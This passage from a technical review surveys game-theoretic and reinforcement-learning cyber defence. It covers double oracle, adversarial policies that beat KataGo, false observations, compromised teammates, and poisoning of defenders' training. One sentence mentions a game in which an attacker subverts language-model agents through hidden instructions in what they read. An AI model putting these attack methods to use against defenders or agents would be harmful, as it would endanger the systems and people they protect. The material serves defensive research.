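| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | Equilibrium within the pools | Loss | New response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard A | Hit A | Guard A, hit A | 0 | Attacker: hit B |
| 2 | Guard A | Hit A, hit B | Guard A, hit B | 1 | Defender: guard B |
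| 3 | Guard A, guard B | Hit A, hit B | Guard A with probability 3/4, hit A with probability 1/4 | 0.75 | None |

The best responses also put limits on the value of the game. In round 1, the best attack on a guard at A does 1 unit of damage, so the defender can guarantee a loss of at most 1. The best defence against an attacker who always hits A reduces the loss to 0, so the value is at least 0. The limits are the same in round 2. In round 3, both limits are 0.75 and the algorithm stops.

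The operator has to keep the whole pool of policies from double oracle, draw one with the equilibrium probabilities, and keep the draw secret. Always deploying the last policy added, here "guard B", would lose 3 a day to a best response.

All the agents in a team must act on the same draw. In the earlier game with two defenders, separate draws halved the share of attacks the team could stop. Neural-network teams could lose more, because separate draws would combine agents that had never trained together.

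### Learned responses and their price

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium if the best responses are exact and both sides have finitely many strategies. This guarantee is little help in cyber defence because, as *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) acknowledges, the policy space is finite but far too large to enumerate. Even a defender that sees 100 yes-or-no readings and picks one of four actions has 4 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules.

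Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the deep-learning form of double oracle, use reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response and simulation to estimate how each policy in one pool does against each policy in the other. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) applied this combination to choosing which security alerts to investigate. Its algorithm stops when neither side's new policy beats the current mixture.

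When responses are learned, meeting that stopping rule shows only that training failed to find an improvement. Suppose the attacker's training in round 1 of the two-cell game never discovers cell B. The algorithm then stops with "always guard A" and a measured exploitability of 0, although the true value is 0.25. Any exploitability measured within the pool can be too low in this way. A new attacker trained by a different method from the one used to fill the pool is more likely to find what the first attacker missed.

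PSRO also takes a lot of computation. Twelve rounds with one new policy per side require 24 training runs, and the number of pairings to simulate is the product of the two pool sizes. Two pools of 14 policies make 196 pairings. An official CAGE 4 score uses 100 games, and playing that many for every pairing would take 19,600 games.

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, address the cost of training with potential-based reward shaping. In this technique the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), such as the share of machines under the player's control, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends:

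Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The player can't change the starting state, and the last term is zero if the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of a run. The extra reward then gives earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. Bonuses that don't have this form can lead an attacker to take actions that earn reward but don't help it reach its goal. The progress reward of Potteiger and colleagues, which gave credit for flooding machines, may have had this effect.

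### Multiple response oracles

Palmer and colleagues also extend double oracle to multiple response oracles, so that several training methods can supply responses. This is sensible because the strongest method differed between networks in the attacker tests in the previous section. The extension also lets researchers compare different groups' defenders within one game.

*AI vs. AI*, Miles's poster from the UK defence programme, reports that exploitability fell in two simulators when attacker and defender were trained together. It fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in the second CAGE challenge, where the attacker learned by deep reinforcement learning, and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in PrimAITE, where the attacker came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate strategies. The deployed defence is a weighted set of policies.

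The poster defines exploitability as the payoff the attacker gains by switching from its current strategies to a newly trained one, so the figure depends on the old attackers as well as on the defender. In the two-cell game, if the defender always guards A and the attacker currently hits A 90 percent of the time, the attacker gains 0.9 by switching to B. If the attacker already hit B every time, it would gain nothing by switching, so the measure would fall from 0.9 to 0 without any change in the defender.

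For the same reason, −12.50 does not mean that the defender is unbeatable. A true best response can never do worse than the strategies the attacker already has, so a negative value means that training did not find one. Miles takes the result to mean that the attacker could not find a best response, and calls this the desired outcome. The result is encouraging only to the extent that the attacker was trained well, and the tests in the previous section are a reason not to rely on a single learning method.

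### CyGym and its equilibrium defender

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) built CyGym, a simulator for double oracle, and used it to study Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against critical infrastructure in the US. The simulated network has Windows servers but no infrastructure process behind them. In the main experiment, the network starts with 10 devices and can grow to 20, the attacker owns five outright, and a run lasts 30 steps.

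Their method, DOAR, handles actions that can target any combination of devices. It uses a critic, a neural network that predicts an action's long-run reward. For each device separately, DOAR scores the possible actions, keeps the best five, and picks one at random with a preference for high scores. It then merges the picks into one joint action. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that this can miss actions that work only in combination. If the attacker's search misses a combined attack, the defender never trains against it and looks safer than it is.

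The table shows how three defences did against the DOAR attacker.

| Defence | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DOAR | 1,328 | −14.7 |
| None | 1,274 | −38.4 |
| Fixed schedule (scan every 7 days, reset every 30) | 840 | −442.2 |

The DOAR defender scored best on its own reward, but the attacker also did better against it than against an undefended network. This can happen because the game is not zero-sum. The defender earns reward for completed work and loses reward for each intervention, so it leaves intruders in place when removing them would reduce its reward more than leaving them would. In further experiments, the defender scanned less when work was more valuable and sometimes stopped defending when defence carried a high penalty. A plant operator who overvalued production in the reward could get a defender that leaves an intruder alone.

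An equilibrium has to withstand the best available response. Random, idle and scheduled opponents are too weak to test this, so DOAR's wins over them do not confirm that its pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium. Lanier and Vorobeychik take the wins as confirmation, but they report no test with a new attacker trained against the final defender.

Their results also illustrate why an equilibrium attacker is a poor test of a defence. The DOAR attacker was trained against a different defender, and against the scheduled defence it earned 840, less than the 1,044 earned by an attacker that chose its actions at random.

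### Larger networks and cheaper payoffs

In their 2026 scaling paper, Lanier and Vorobeychik combined this method with the short lists of devices described earlier. The list grows with the logarithm of the network's size. With their setting, it has one device in a network of ten and four in a network of 10,000. The list can change at every step, but even in the larger network its length rules out any attack that needs five devices at the same moment.

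The new version, MetaDOAR, had the highest average payoff per device at every size. With 1,000 devices, its payoff was 0.140, compared with 0.070 for DOAR. With 10,000 devices, it was 0.010, compared with 0.006 for DOAR. Each figure is an average over two training runs.

This measure averages the two players' payoffs, so it is hard to draw conclusions about robustness from it. In a zero-sum game like the one the paper defines, the two payoffs would cancel and the average would always be 0. The positive figures must therefore come from rewards that don't cancel, and a higher average could reflect a better attacker, a better defender or both. The payoffs also come from policies inside the pools. In the 1,000-device game, the payoffs levelled off after about three rounds, which could mean the search had reached an equilibrium or had stopped finding better responses.

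Simulating all the pairings is the other step that takes a lot of computation. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik reduce the computation in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (September 2026) by simulating only some pairings and predicting the rest from earlier results. Their method prioritizes pairings that are uncertain and likely to affect the equilibrium. If the attacker never uses a strategy in equilibrium, a wrong payoff in that strategy's column doesn't affect the defender's best choice.

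They work out how many pairings must be exact. If the pools have n_D and n_A policies, and the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A of them, it is enough to simulate

B\* = n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

pairings. With pools of 21 policies each and two in use on each side, this is 80 out of 441. With 12 in use on each side it is 360, and the method saves little. The saving is therefore smallest when the defence has to mix many policies to stay unpredictable.

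In tests on synthetic games with 21 strategies per side, the method used 256 simulated runs over twelve rounds, while simulating everything took 784. In one game, exploitability was 0.024 of the full payoff range with the method and 0.036 with full simulation, a difference that could be chance. In a game about dividing soldiers between battlefields, full simulation had lower exploitability (0.045 compared with 0.082). These measurements are exact because every strategy in each game is known.

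The cyber tests are narrower. Lanier and colleagues gave each side a fixed pool of policies, six in CyGym and seven in a new game where the attacker subverts language-model agents by hiding instructions in what they read. Most of the payoffs were already available, and the task was to choose which of the remaining 11 or 13 to simulate. The new method reached the lowest exploitability with its first choice, where exploitability is the most that either side could gain by switching to another policy in the same pool. The experiment supports the claim that the method solves a given pool with few simulations, but it did not test attackers from outside the pool.

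### Attackers with actions outside the model

Every method so far assumes a fixed list of attacker actions. An equilibrium's guarantee covers only strategies built from that list, so a new exploit can defeat the defender, much as a stealthier exploit defeated KEEP's defence in tests by Potteiger and colleagues.

CyGym partly addresses zero-day exploits, which are attacks the defender doesn't know about. Both sides know a probability distribution over possible exploits, but only the attacker knows which one it has. The defender trains to do well on average across this distribution. Once the attacker uses the exploit, CyGym adds it to the list of known actions.

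In this version of the game, the DOAR defender did reduce the DOAR attacker's score, from 954 against an undefended network to 612. Telling the defender about one exploit in advance helped most when there were few possible exploits, because the warning was then more likely to be about the one the attacker had. However, the distribution of possible exploits has to include the real one or something like it. A designer can fairly easily list possible undiscovered flaws in known software, but it is much harder to anticipate a new kind of action, such as a way of hiding from the monitoring system.

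An average over possible exploits can also hide the worst one. If nine exploits each cause the defender a loss of 1 and a tenth causes a loss of 50, the average loss is 5.9 when all ten are equally likely. An attacker who can search for exploits, instead of receiving one at random, will look for the one that causes the loss of 50.

### The evidence from Go

Joint training is much easier in Go than in cyber defence. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and programs have played enormous numbers of games against themselves. If joint training reliably removed weaknesses, Go programs should be among the hardest opponents to exploit.

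Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It plays Go poorly by ordinary standards but wins by luring KataGo into a blunder. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones and does not protect it until it is too late. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

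KataGo's developers could then train against a known attack, as a cyber defender can after a good red-team test. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied three defences: training on hand-made positions that feature the attack, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender train against each other, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the attacks already discovered, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

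The repeated rounds resemble the alternating training described above, and an evaluation against the attackers from those rounds would have made the defence look successful. The new attacks mostly belonged to a known family, so the defender had learned to recognise particular attacks of that kind but was still vulnerable to others. Something similar may be true of Wrecker, Trident and KEEP, since training KEEP against one attacker that returns to captured machines does not necessarily teach it to evict others that do the same.

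The effect may be smaller in cyber defence, because a network defender can often recover from a mistake, whereas a single blunder can decide a game of Go. An intruder also may not have a copy of the defender to practise on. But real attackers can invent actions, which Go players can't, and in a plant one mistake may be enough to wreck a pump. The Go results are strong evidence that beating the attackers it trained with isn't sufficient reason to accept a defender, though they don't establish that robust cyber defenders are impossible.

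### Defenders that keep learning

If a new attacker can defeat a defender that has stopped learning, the defender could keep learning after deployment. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) give the defender a conjecture, which is a set of possible models of the system and the attacker, with a probability for each. The defender updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and improves its strategy by simulating a few steps ahead under the conjectured model. The set doesn't have to include the true model. They prove that the conjecture converges to the models that best fit the observations, and in their tests on an IT testbed, the defender adapted to a changing environment.

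The best fit may still be a poor guide to an attacker who changes behaviour on purpose. In the two-cell game, suppose the defender tracks how often each cell has been hit and guards the one where the expected loss is larger. It guards A whenever more than a quarter of past attacks hit A, and B otherwise. An attacker who knows this rule can always predict which cell is guarded and hit the other. The attacker hits B until the share of hits on A falls to a quarter or less, then hits A once the defender moves to B. In the long run a quarter of attacks hit A and the rest hit B, all unguarded, so the average loss is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5. Always guarding A would lose only 1.

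Randomizing the choice of which cell to guard limits the defender's long-run average loss. The Hedge algorithm guards each cell with a probability that falls exponentially with the total loss that guarding it would have brought so far. Over T days, its expected average loss exceeds that of the best single cell in hindsight by at most 3√(ln 2 / 2T), which is about 0.18 after 100 days. Always guarding that best cell loses at most 0.75 a day on average, whatever the attacker does, so Hedge's expected loss is at most about 0.93 a day over the first 100 days, and this bound falls toward 0.75 as T grows.

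An attacker can still get Hedge to leave A almost unguarded. If it hits B for months, the defender learns to guard B nearly all the time and loses very little. The attacker then hits A once and almost certainly does 3 units of damage. Averaged over those months, the loss is tiny and the guarantee holds, even if the 3 units are a pump that nobody can repair. A rule that keeps the guard at A at least half the time would halve the chance of such damage, but it would also raise the loss during the months of attacks on B to at least 0.5 a day.

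To defend against attackers who acquire new capabilities, Potteiger and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with behaviour trees, which are branching sets of conditions that determine what an agent does next. A defence that adapts to changes in the attacker has to recognise them, which gives the attacker another opportunity to mislead it. The selector in CardiffUni misidentified a slower version of Meander even without any deception.

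Some operators may be unable to use continued learning. Miles notes that military defenders will often run where poor connections and safety and security rules limit live retraining. Where retraining is possible, the operator can test each update against stored attackers and a newly trained one before it goes live. This slows adaptation but stops an intruder from changing the policy within a single attack. The guarantee for Hedge also assumes that the defender learns every day which cell the attacker hit. A real defender relies on alerts and logs, which miss some attacks and which an intruder may be able to alter.

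## Attacks on what the defending team sees, says and is made of

An intruder who can alter alerts and logs may not need a clever route through the network. It can also forge the messages that defending agents send each other, take over an agent, or tamper with the data from which the team learns. Researchers usually set a limit on each of these powers:

- False observations. An agent whose true reading is o receives z instead, and no entry of z differs from o by more than ε (‖z − o‖∞ ≤ ε). For yes-or-no alerts, the limit is the number of alerts the attacker can flip.
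- False messages. The attacker can rewrite what passes over up to k of the links between agents.
- Takeover. The attacker chooses the actions of up to k of the N agents, and the others don't know which ones.
- Poisoning. The attacker changes a limited number of the records used in training.

Damage from an attack on one agent spreads through the team because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. In the earlier game, where both defenders must be at the attacked cell to stop an attack, a coordinated pair stops half of the attacks. If the attacker takes over one defender, the pair stops none, even though the other still follows the plan. Messages can spread an error further: if one of eight agents receives a false reading and passes it on, the other seven may act on it too.

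Most of the experiments below use games, or learned controllers that run traffic lights or a power grid rather than guard them. Only two test attacks on a network defender, and in both the defender is a single agent.

### False readings

Learned traffic lights may rely on reports from passing vehicles, which exposes them to false data. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), a small group of vehicles learns to send false information to trained signals at several intersections to shorten its own trips, without knowing the signals' policies. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) assumes an even weaker attacker, one person at the roadside who can observe a lane and invent vehicle reports. For attacks like these, a limit on the number of fake reports makes more sense than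 a small ε, since ten invented cars can make an empty lane look full.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of attacks on learned teams. It covers 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and voltage control, with real traffic and grid data for the last two. False observations came from random noise, from calculations using the victim's own neural network, or from attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker could shift every agent's observations by up to 0.1 or a single agent's by up to 0.2.

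Robustness to one kind of attack often did not carry over to another. A team that tolerated disturbed actions by all its agents could still fail when only one agent received false observations. Teams that cooperated better were more robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. A good score in an undisturbed simulation is therefore little evidence of how a defender would cope with a strong attack.

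Ordinary design choices also affected robustness. Many teams use a single neural network for all agents, which speeds up training, but Li and colleagues found that this can reduce robustness. Better settings alone raised robustness by an average of 35 percent across many kinds of disturbance, including random noise, so the figure doesn't measure how much the worst case improved.

Adversarial training is another option. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) trained a grid controller on false measurements optimized by an attacker with full access to the controller's neural network. In simulations, the controller kept voltages stable under attack. The controller is a single agent, so the result doesn't cover errors that spread between controllers.

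### Training to limit regret

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, prepare an agent for false readings without training it against an attacker. Their idea is to avoid actions whose result depends heavily on whether the reading is true. Suppose an agent reads the level in a tank, and the attacker may have shifted the reading by up to ε:

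| Action | Reward if the reading is true | Worst reward within ε | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill fast | 10 | −40 | 50 |
| Fill slowly | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Stop filling | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary agent fills fast. An agent that only minimizes regret stops filling, because stopping always gives the same poor result and so has no regret. One version of the method avoids this excessive caution by maximizing the expected reward minus β times the regret. With β = 0.5, the three actions score −15, 7 and 1, so the agent fills slowly. In this one-step example, the agent ignores the attacker when β = 0 and plans for the worst case when β = 1.

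Over many steps, the method works as follows:

1. The agent observes z and picks an action a.
2. The training program searches the states within ε of z for the one where a would bring the smallest reward, and subtracts that reward from the one that z seems to promise.
3. It adds the regret expected later, discounted by γ, which gives δ(z, a) = R(z, a) − min R(s, a) + γ E[δ(z′, a′)], where the minimum is over states s within ε of z.
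4. A neural network learns to predict δ, and the policy favors actions for which it is small.

In a driving task, this can mean leaving more room around other cars, so that an error in a distance reading matters less.

Belaire and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each finished defence and let it shift readings about 20 percent further than the defence was designed to handle. The table gives average scores for highway driving.

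| Defence | No attack | Attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 3.7 |
| RADIAL (keeps actions the same for similar readings) | 28.6 | 2.4 |
| WocaR (plans for the worst case) | 21.5 | 6.2 |
| Regret | 24.9 | 22.7 |

In another test, an attacker falsified a few readings at well-chosen moments. RADIAL changed its action in only 5 percent of these attempts but finished with a score of 4.2, compared with about 22 without an attack. A version of the regret method changed its action 60 percent of the time and still scored 20.1. How often an attack changes the defender's action is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does.

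Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham followed up with *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024), which replaced the worst nearby state with an estimate of which true state an attacker would most likely have disguised as the current reading. They then trained attackers for 500 episodes against each finished policy. A simulated two-legged robot's score fell from 5,341 without an attack to 4,931 under attack, and a four-legged robot's fell from 5,580 to 3,205. The older regret method scored lower under attack on both (3,864 and 2,756).

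Both defences therefore faced attackers that had practised against them, although the measured losses are only lower bounds. Both methods assume that the false reading is close to the true one, but an intruder who controls a sensor can report any value, and a yes-or-no alert can't change by a small amount. All these tests used a single agent, so they don't cover coordinated false readings sent to several members of a team.

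An earlier approach tries to detect and repair false observations before the policy uses them. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) trains the repair network on two kinds of attack and finds that it also works well against two others. This is useful evidence about known attacks, but facing an attacker who can practise against the repair network is a harder test.

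### Misleading a team without forging anything

An attacker can also mislead a defender through its behaviour, which the defender partly relies on for its observations. Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, trained an attacker to do this in the CAGE simulator, CybORG. The defender had done well against the scripted attackers, but the learned attacker reduced the defender's ability to protect the target server by more than 40 percent.

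Sub-PLAY applies the same approach to teams. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, tested it in two simple chase games, in which two or three trained predators hunt prey controlled by the attacker. The prey often can't see all the predators, and this makes it hard to learn one good escape policy. Sub-PLAY deals with the problem in four steps:

1. Divide the game by how many predators a prey can see. With three predators there are four cases, from none to three.
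2. Train a separate policy for each case.
3. Copy some experience between similar cases, because some are rare. In one setting, prey saw no predators only 4 percent of the time.
4. During the game, switch to the policy for the current case.

The attack reduced the predators' performance to between 52 and 59 percent of what they achieved against prey that moved at a fixed speed and direction. With two prey and three predators, the share of games in which the predators caught prey fell from 90 to 58 percent. Even when the prey could never see the predators, the catch rate was only 64 percent. The prey had learned to flee to the edge of the map at top speed, so much of the attack's success didn't depend on reacting to the predators.

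The attack exploits weaknesses of the trained team and does not succeed through speed alone. Against predators that followed a hand-written rule, the Sub-PLAY prey was caught slightly more often than the simple prey, with a catch rate of 31 percent compared with 26 percent. The attacker also took much less time to train than the predators. With one widely used learning method, it took 46 minutes, compared with an average of 32 hours for the predators.

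Three defences gave little protection. The attack still worked after five rounds of retraining against it, and continued fine-tuning of the predators' policies had only a limited effect. The third defence, switching between policies from a trained pool, changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3 percent when attackers had practised against the whole pool. If they had practised against only a third of it, effectiveness fell by an average of 13 percent over 30 settings, although it rose in a few.

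Ma and colleagues recommend making the pool more diverse and replacing its policies from time to time. Their results suggest that the benefit depends on keeping most of the pool secret. That is hard for a vendor that sells the same defence to many plants, because an attacker could buy a copy and practise on it.

### A teammate whose loyalty is unknown

To teach agents when to distrust a teammate, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, give each agent i a hidden type θᵢ, which is 0 if the agent is loyal and 1 if the attacker controls it. The agent's policy chooses an action aᵢ, and the action it actually carries out is

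āᵢ = aᵢ if θᵢ = 0,  āᵢ = âᵢ if θᵢ = 1,

where âᵢ is the attacker's choice. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw the agents' types at the start of a run. The attacker controls at most one agent, and this doesn't change during the run.
2. Let the attacker's policy act for that agent, and update this policy quickly so that it stays close to a best response to the current team.
3. Have each loyal agent estimate, from what it has observed so far, how likely each teammate is to be compromised. A neural network makes the estimate and learns from the true types, which are available only in training.
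4. Update the team's policies more slowly, with these estimates as an extra input.

An example shows why the estimates help. Suppose an agent scores 10 if it relies on a loyal teammate, −10 if it relies on a compromised one and 4 if it works alone. Relying on the teammate has an expected score of 10(1 − p) − 10p, where p is the probability of compromise, so working alone is better once p exceeds 0.3. If p starts at 0.2, an agent that never updates it will always rely on the teammate. Suppose also that a compromised teammate makes a strange move 60 percent of the time and a loyal one 10 percent of the time. An agent that updates p will raise it to 0.6 after one strange move and start working alone.

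Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, such a policy does at least as well as one that uses only the initial probabilities, because the estimates converge to the true types. An attacker can delay this by imitating a loyal agent, but the longer it hides, the more chances to do harm it gives up. As with the Hedge algorithm, however, a long-run guarantee doesn't rule out one disastrous act after months of good behaviour.

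They tested the method in a small matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft II battle. In each, they froze the trained team and trained an attacker to control each member in turn. The team received close to the highest reward possible under attack, and did about as well as a team that was told which member was compromised. When no member was compromised, it cooperated about as well as an ordinary team.

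The StarCraft battles show how one compromised unit can mislead its teammates without sending messages. In one battle, it walked away and drew two loyal units with it, leaving one unit to face three opponents. In another, against a team trained without updated estimates, it moved forward as if to help. Two damaged units then retreated and exposed a weaker one to enemy fire.

This is the strongest evidence here for a defence against takeover, because the attackers trained against the finished team. But it comes from games with one compromised agent per run. An intruder on a real network spreads from machine to machine and could take over a second agent partway through. Two compromised agents could also behave in ways that make each other look loyal.

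The agents in the 2023 study also resisted false observations, although they had trained only against takeovers. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a false observation does harm only by changing an agent's action. The larger 2025 study, which has the same lead author and covers more tasks, including traffic and voltage control, found that robustness to one kind of attack often fails to transfer to another. A designer should therefore test each kind separately.

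A recent successor, *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), develops a theory of learning while an attacker overwrites the actions of some agents. The learner never identifies the compromised agents or estimates what they did. This avoids the harm of wrongly accusing a loyal agent, but the theory assumes that a central policy chooses every agent's actions, and many plants divide their defence among agents to avoid such central control.

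### Checking messages

Redundancy is the simplest protection against false messages. Suppose three agents report the water level in a tank as 640, 650 and 900 millimetres, and the last report is false. The mean is 730, but the median is 650. If at most k of 2k + 1 reports are false, the median lies within the range of the honest ones, even if the attacker knows the team uses the median. But if a majority of the reports are false, the attacker can move the median anywhere.

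The reports have to come from separate sensors over separate links, or one intrusion could corrupt them all. If only one agent can observe a tank, its report can't be compared with another agent's. A physical check like BALLAST's comparison of volume and flow can replace some of the missing reports.

Attackers can also corrupt messages during training, when agents may learn by exchanging estimates of how good each action is. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) gives a method that converges to the optimal values even when attackers corrupt some of the communication links. The guarantee covers corrupted links, a more limited threat than corrupted agents. The paper cites earlier proofs that honest agents generally can't calculate the exact average of their rewards when other agents in the network send false information.

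Another approach is to identify suspicious senders and stop listening to them. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, tests this on simulated grids of 25 and 100 traffic lights that exchange information with their neighbours. The attacker controls 10, 20 or 30 percent of the lights. Depending on the attack, these lights stay in one phase, invert their queue readings, receive noisy readings or all aim for the same phase. The detector works in four steps:

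1. Record what each light observed and did during a run.
2. Sort the observations into eight typical situations, and summarize how each light moves between situations and actions. A light stuck in one phase has an unusually simple pattern.
3. Measure how far each light's use of its communication links departs from the sparse pattern expected in training.
4. Give each light a suspicion score based on how much it stands out from the rest, flag the highest scores and, optionally, cut the message links to those lights.

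Murimi measures detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised light has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With 100 lights, 10 percent of them compromised, the detector's AUC was 0.982 for both the fixed-phase and the coordinated attack. With 25 lights, it was 0.843 for inverted readings.

These figures are encouraging for crude attacks, but the detector is given the share of lights that are compromised and flags exactly that many. An operator would not know that share, and one who assumed 10 percent when nothing was wrong would cut off ten uncompromised lights in a grid of 100. The attacks also follow fixed rules, so Murimi did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and makes a compromised light behave normally most of the time. Cutting the links also leaves the attacker in control of the intersection.

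### Poisoned training

Poisoning weakens a defender before it is deployed. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, using an emulated network of 100 machines with no physical process. The defender can isolate or reconnect machines, or move a critical server to another location. In the harder of two scenarios, the best policy without poisoning protects the server and keeps 82 machines safe and connected.

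The attacker in that scenario can see 51 of the machines. It has no access to the defender's neural network, so it trains a substitute on the machines it can see. At each training step, it then falsifies the reported state of a few machines to make the defender's best action look as bad as possible. In the strongest version, it marks up to two clean machines from a fixed list of eight as compromised, and up to two compromised machines from a fixed list of two as clean.

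After this poisoning, the intruder captured the critical server in almost every experiment. Random errors did far less harm. Han and colleagues found the defender's results hardly changed as long as its detection system caught at least 75 percent of compromised machines. A test with random sensor errors can therefore make a defender look much safer than it is. The attack also worked when the defender used a different learning algorithm from the attacker's substitute, so keeping the algorithm secret gave little protection.

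Their countermeasure, called inversion, tries to undo the false reports:

1. For each reported state, find the action that the defender currently prefers.
2. Search all the machines for the few changes that would make this action look best.
3. Make those changes, and train on the corrected record, either alone or alongside the original.

With inversion, the intruder captured the server in less than 30 percent of experiments on average, down from almost 100 percent. Inversion helped even when the defender guessed the number of false reports wrongly, and it usually did little harm when there was no attack. But it slowed training considerably, because the search covers every machine.

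Han and colleagues did not test inversion against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could look for false reports that survive the correction. The method also treats the defender's current preference as a guide to the truth, so it may remove a genuine alert that should have changed that preference. An attacker who starts poisoning training before the defender has learned anything useful might benefit from this.

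The effect of poisoning on a team depends on how its agents learn. If they share one neural network or one pool of experience, false records from a single part of the plant can change every agent's policy. Separate training would contain the damage, but each agent would have less data to learn from and would also have to learn to cooperate with teammates whose training might be poisoned.

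## Simulated factories, ships, vehicles and water plants

Few researchers have tested learned defending teams on systems that control machinery. Alqithami simulates a factory. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) simulates a ship's machinery controls, and *Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (Cheah, Stone and colleagues) simulates a truck convoy. None of these studies reports training a new attacker against the finished team, so the results are weak evidence of how these teams would perform against an attacker who studies the defence.

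Two other studies concern detectors, which raise alarms but take no action. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers to evade detectors and tested them on a physical rig that mixes liquids. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) trained an attacker and a detector against each other in a simulated chemical plant.

| Setting | Physical process | Defence | Attacker | Main measures | New attacker trained against the finished defence? |
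|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Synthetic sensor readings only | Eight local agents and a coordinator | Learns alongside the defenders | Reward, detection rate and delay | No |
| Ship | None | Two agents | Script, from targeted to random | Wins, draws and losses | No |
| Truck convoy | Position and route | Two agents in the hardest test | Script with varied source and timing | Arrival of trucks and cargo | No |
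| Mixing rig | Real tanks, pump and valves | Five detectors | Two agents that learn in simulation | Detection rate, error in the process | Yes |
| Chemical plant | Simulated reactor | One detector made of three models | Learns in turn with the detector | Detection score and delay | No |

### Nine defenders in a factory

Alqithami's system, HAMARL, runs on an extended version of CyberBattleSim. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes CyberBattleSim as a platform for training attackers in abstract enterprise networks. The extended version adds eight factory cells and 64 sensors, with synthetic readings for temperature, vibration, pressure and flow. Each local defender sees the sensor readings and five network statistics for its own cell. The coordinator sees a summary of all eight cells and can isolate part of the network, patch every cell or restart a compromised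 machine. The attacker can scan the network, move to another cell, flood the network with traffic or tamper with data. All ten agents train together for 1,000 episodes.

A local defender earns 1 for a correct detection and loses 0.2 for a false alarm or 1 for a missed attack. These rewards favor frequent alarms. If p is the probability of an attack, raising an alarm earns p − 0.2(1 − p) on average. Staying silent earns −p on average, assuming silence about a healthy cell earns nothing. Raising an alarm therefore earns more on average whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

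The coordinator's reward is

R = −0.1 × (compromised cells) − 0.01 × (downtime) + 0.2 × (uptime)

If uptime and downtime each count as one unit per step, stopping the factory lowers the reward by 0.21 per step, while leaving two cells compromised lowers it by only 0.2. A short shutdown can still raise the total reward if it keeps the intruder out for long enough. However, the penalty for a compromised cell is the same whether it makes slightly faulty parts or is about to injure somebody.

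Alqithami compared HAMARL with a flat team, which has no coordinator, and with a rule-based detection system. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with the range in brackets. Recall is the share of attacks detected, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

| Measure | Rule-based system | Flat team | HAMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 281 (264 to 299) | 1,423 (1,381 to 1,465) | 1,405 (1,355 to 1,463) |
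| Recall | 0.48 (0.40 to 0.54) | 0.703 (0.698 to 0.708) | 0.700 (0.696 to 0.707) |
| Precision | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.55) | 0.934 (0.932 to 0.935) | 0.933 (0.932 to 0.934) |
| Accuracy | 50.8% (47.0 to 54.0) | 82.7% (82.4 to 82.9) | 82.5% (82.3 to 82.9) |
| Mean time to detection | 99.1 (99.0 to 99.2) | 499.9 (496.4 to 502.3) | 499.8 (499.1 to 500.2) |

The average rewards of HAMARL and the flat team differ by 18 points, while rewards for the same method differ by more than 80 points between seeds, so the coordinator brought no measurable benefit here. It also slowed training. With eight local defenders, 500 episodes took about four minutes on a laptop for HAMARL and under a minute and a half for the flat team.

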